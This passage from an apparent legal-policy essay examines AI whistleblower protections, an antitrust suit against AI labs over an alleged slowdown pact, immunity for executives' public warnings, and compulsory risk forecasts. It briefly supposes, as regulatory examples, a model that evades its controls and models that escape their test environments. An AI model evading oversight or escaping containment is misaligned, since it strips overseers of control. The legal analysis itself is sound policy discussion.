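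The act would probably not protect Evan Hubinger's post. He may well be a covered employee, which means someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. But the act protects disclosures only to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate, and a post on X isn't addressed to any of them. His personal estimate of "more than 10%", mostly about future systems, also isn't information about a specific danger from what Anthropic is doing now. He would have a much better claim if he sent the Attorney General test results showing that a current model could evade its controls.

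*California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) criticises the act for leaving out consultants, outside auditors and staff whose work doesn't directly address critical incidents. Lawmakers removed contractors from the bill before passing it, according to a bill analysis for the California Legislature. Luskin also argues that concerns shouldn't have to result in dramatic harm to deserve protection. The act is less strict than this implies, because it lets an employee report a danger before anyone gets hurt.

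She points out that California employees can already sue if an employer fires them for a reason that violates public policy. State law also forbids employers from controlling their employees' political activities, a term courts have interpreted broadly. An employee whose post called for a law to slow AI development might rely on that protection, though one who posted only an estimate of the risk would have a weaker case.

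Six senators, three from each party, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, supporters say that severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage AI staff from speaking. Luskin notes that the bill would cover contractors and former employees, and would require only that whistleblowers report in good faith. Employees could win double back pay if the company retaliated against them for taking a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That list doesn't include the public either. The bill was still in committee in June 2026 and doesn't appear to have passed since.

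### Sued for slowing down

Acting on a warning also carries legal risks. On 18 September 2026, six days after Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make subscriptions worth less. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

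The Sherman Act forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' supportive posts that day as acceptances, according to Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (2026). They also cite a July statement in which senior staff at several companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The plaintiffs object only to rivals deciding together to slow down, not to a company slowing down alone, according to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

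The plaintiffs' main difficulty is proving an agreement. Elon Musk accepted with the words "Dario is right", which don't commit him to delaying anything. Altman's reply is more useful to the plaintiffs because he wrote that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin. But he was talking about giving the public confidence in safety, which OpenAI could do by itself.

If the companies agreed to slow down, they might violate antitrust law even if their intentions were good. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, without weighing their benefits. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat a pact to slow development the same way because it restricts output. The law firm cites *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), in which engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves. The engineers argued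 that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself could be too dangerous.

Joint safety testing is much easier to defend. According to Legal 500, a former federal trade commissioner and a former head of antitrust at the Justice Department both think companies need no exemption to work together on safety. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. The voluntary accord the companies signed with President Trump on 29 September gave them no immunity.

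Successful antitrust claimants recover three times their loss. If 20 million subscribers each paid $240 a year and a slowdown made the service 5% less valuable, their loss over a year would be $240 million and the award would be $720 million.

As of early December, no court appears to have decided whether the claim is valid. SpaceXAI tried to separate its part of the case and send it to arbitration, which the subscribers opposed in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to separate SpaceXAI's part, according to a 16 November report (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

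Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company therefore face one lawsuit for continuing to develop AI and another for allegedly agreeing to slow down. A company that slowed down on its own would largely rebut both claims, but it would fall behind its rivals.

### Buying protection with an interview

Giving companies immunity if they warn the public could encourage candour. The objection is that a warning takes almost no effort. An executive could tell a journalist that the chance of human extinction is 25% and release a dangerous model the next day, and the people it harmed would have no claim.

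Immunity would also remove a reason to be careful. Suppose a $10 million safeguard would halve the chance of the hospital accident. Under the conduct-only rule, the safeguard cuts the company's expected liability from $40 million to $20 million, so it is worth buying. A company with full immunity saves nothing by installing it. Every company would announce a frightening number to get immunity, and the public could no longer tell which executives were worried.

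A narrower rule would keep the warning out of evidence but let claimants prove carelessness in other ways, as the rule on repairs made after an accident does. This is more defensible, but a warning given in an interview may not make anyone safer, as a repair does. Claimants would also lose good evidence of what the company knew.

Such protection may not be needed. Claimants have quoted Altman's warnings in lawsuits against OpenAI since 2023, and Amodei and Hubinger gave their estimates after that. Fear of lawsuits evidently didn't stop them, though nobody can know how many other executives decided to say nothing.

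### Compulsory estimates

Legislators could instead require every large developer to publish an estimate. Candid companies would then not be at a disadvantage to silent ones, because none could stay silent. For the estimates to be useful, companies would have to specify the outcome, time limit and conditions, show how they reached the estimate, and explain any change since the previous year.

SB 53 requires some disclosure. When large developers release a new model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved, but they don't have to give a probability. They must also send a state office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, usually every three months. Because these summaries are confidential, the public may learn least about the most advanced systems.

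If companies had to publish a p(doom), they could choose a low number and hire someone to justify it, and nobody could prove it wrong. The requirement might also violate the First Amendment. In X Corp. v. Bonta (2024), a federal appeals court ruled against a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The court found that the law probably compelled companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. A law requiring an opinion on human extinction looks at least as vulnerable.

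Shorter-term forecasts about observable events would be easier to check. A developer might have to estimate the chance that each new model will escape its test environment within a year. If it said 2% for each of 20 models and four escaped, the chance of at least that many escapes would be about 1 in 1,700 if its estimates were right and the escapes were independent. Regulators would then have good reason to distrust its other estimates. Such forecasts would show whether the developer understood its own systems, though they wouldn't measure the risk of extinction.

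Companies would worry that claimants could use these forecasts against them. Highway law provides a possible solution. Congress wanted states to identify dangerous roads, but states feared that their lists would help accident victims sue. A federal law therefore keeps those lists out of evidence, and the Supreme Court upheld it in Pierce County v. Guillen (2003). Victims can still use police reports written for other purposes. A similar rule for AI could keep the compulsory forecast out of evidence while still letting claimants use the company's test results, emails and decisions.
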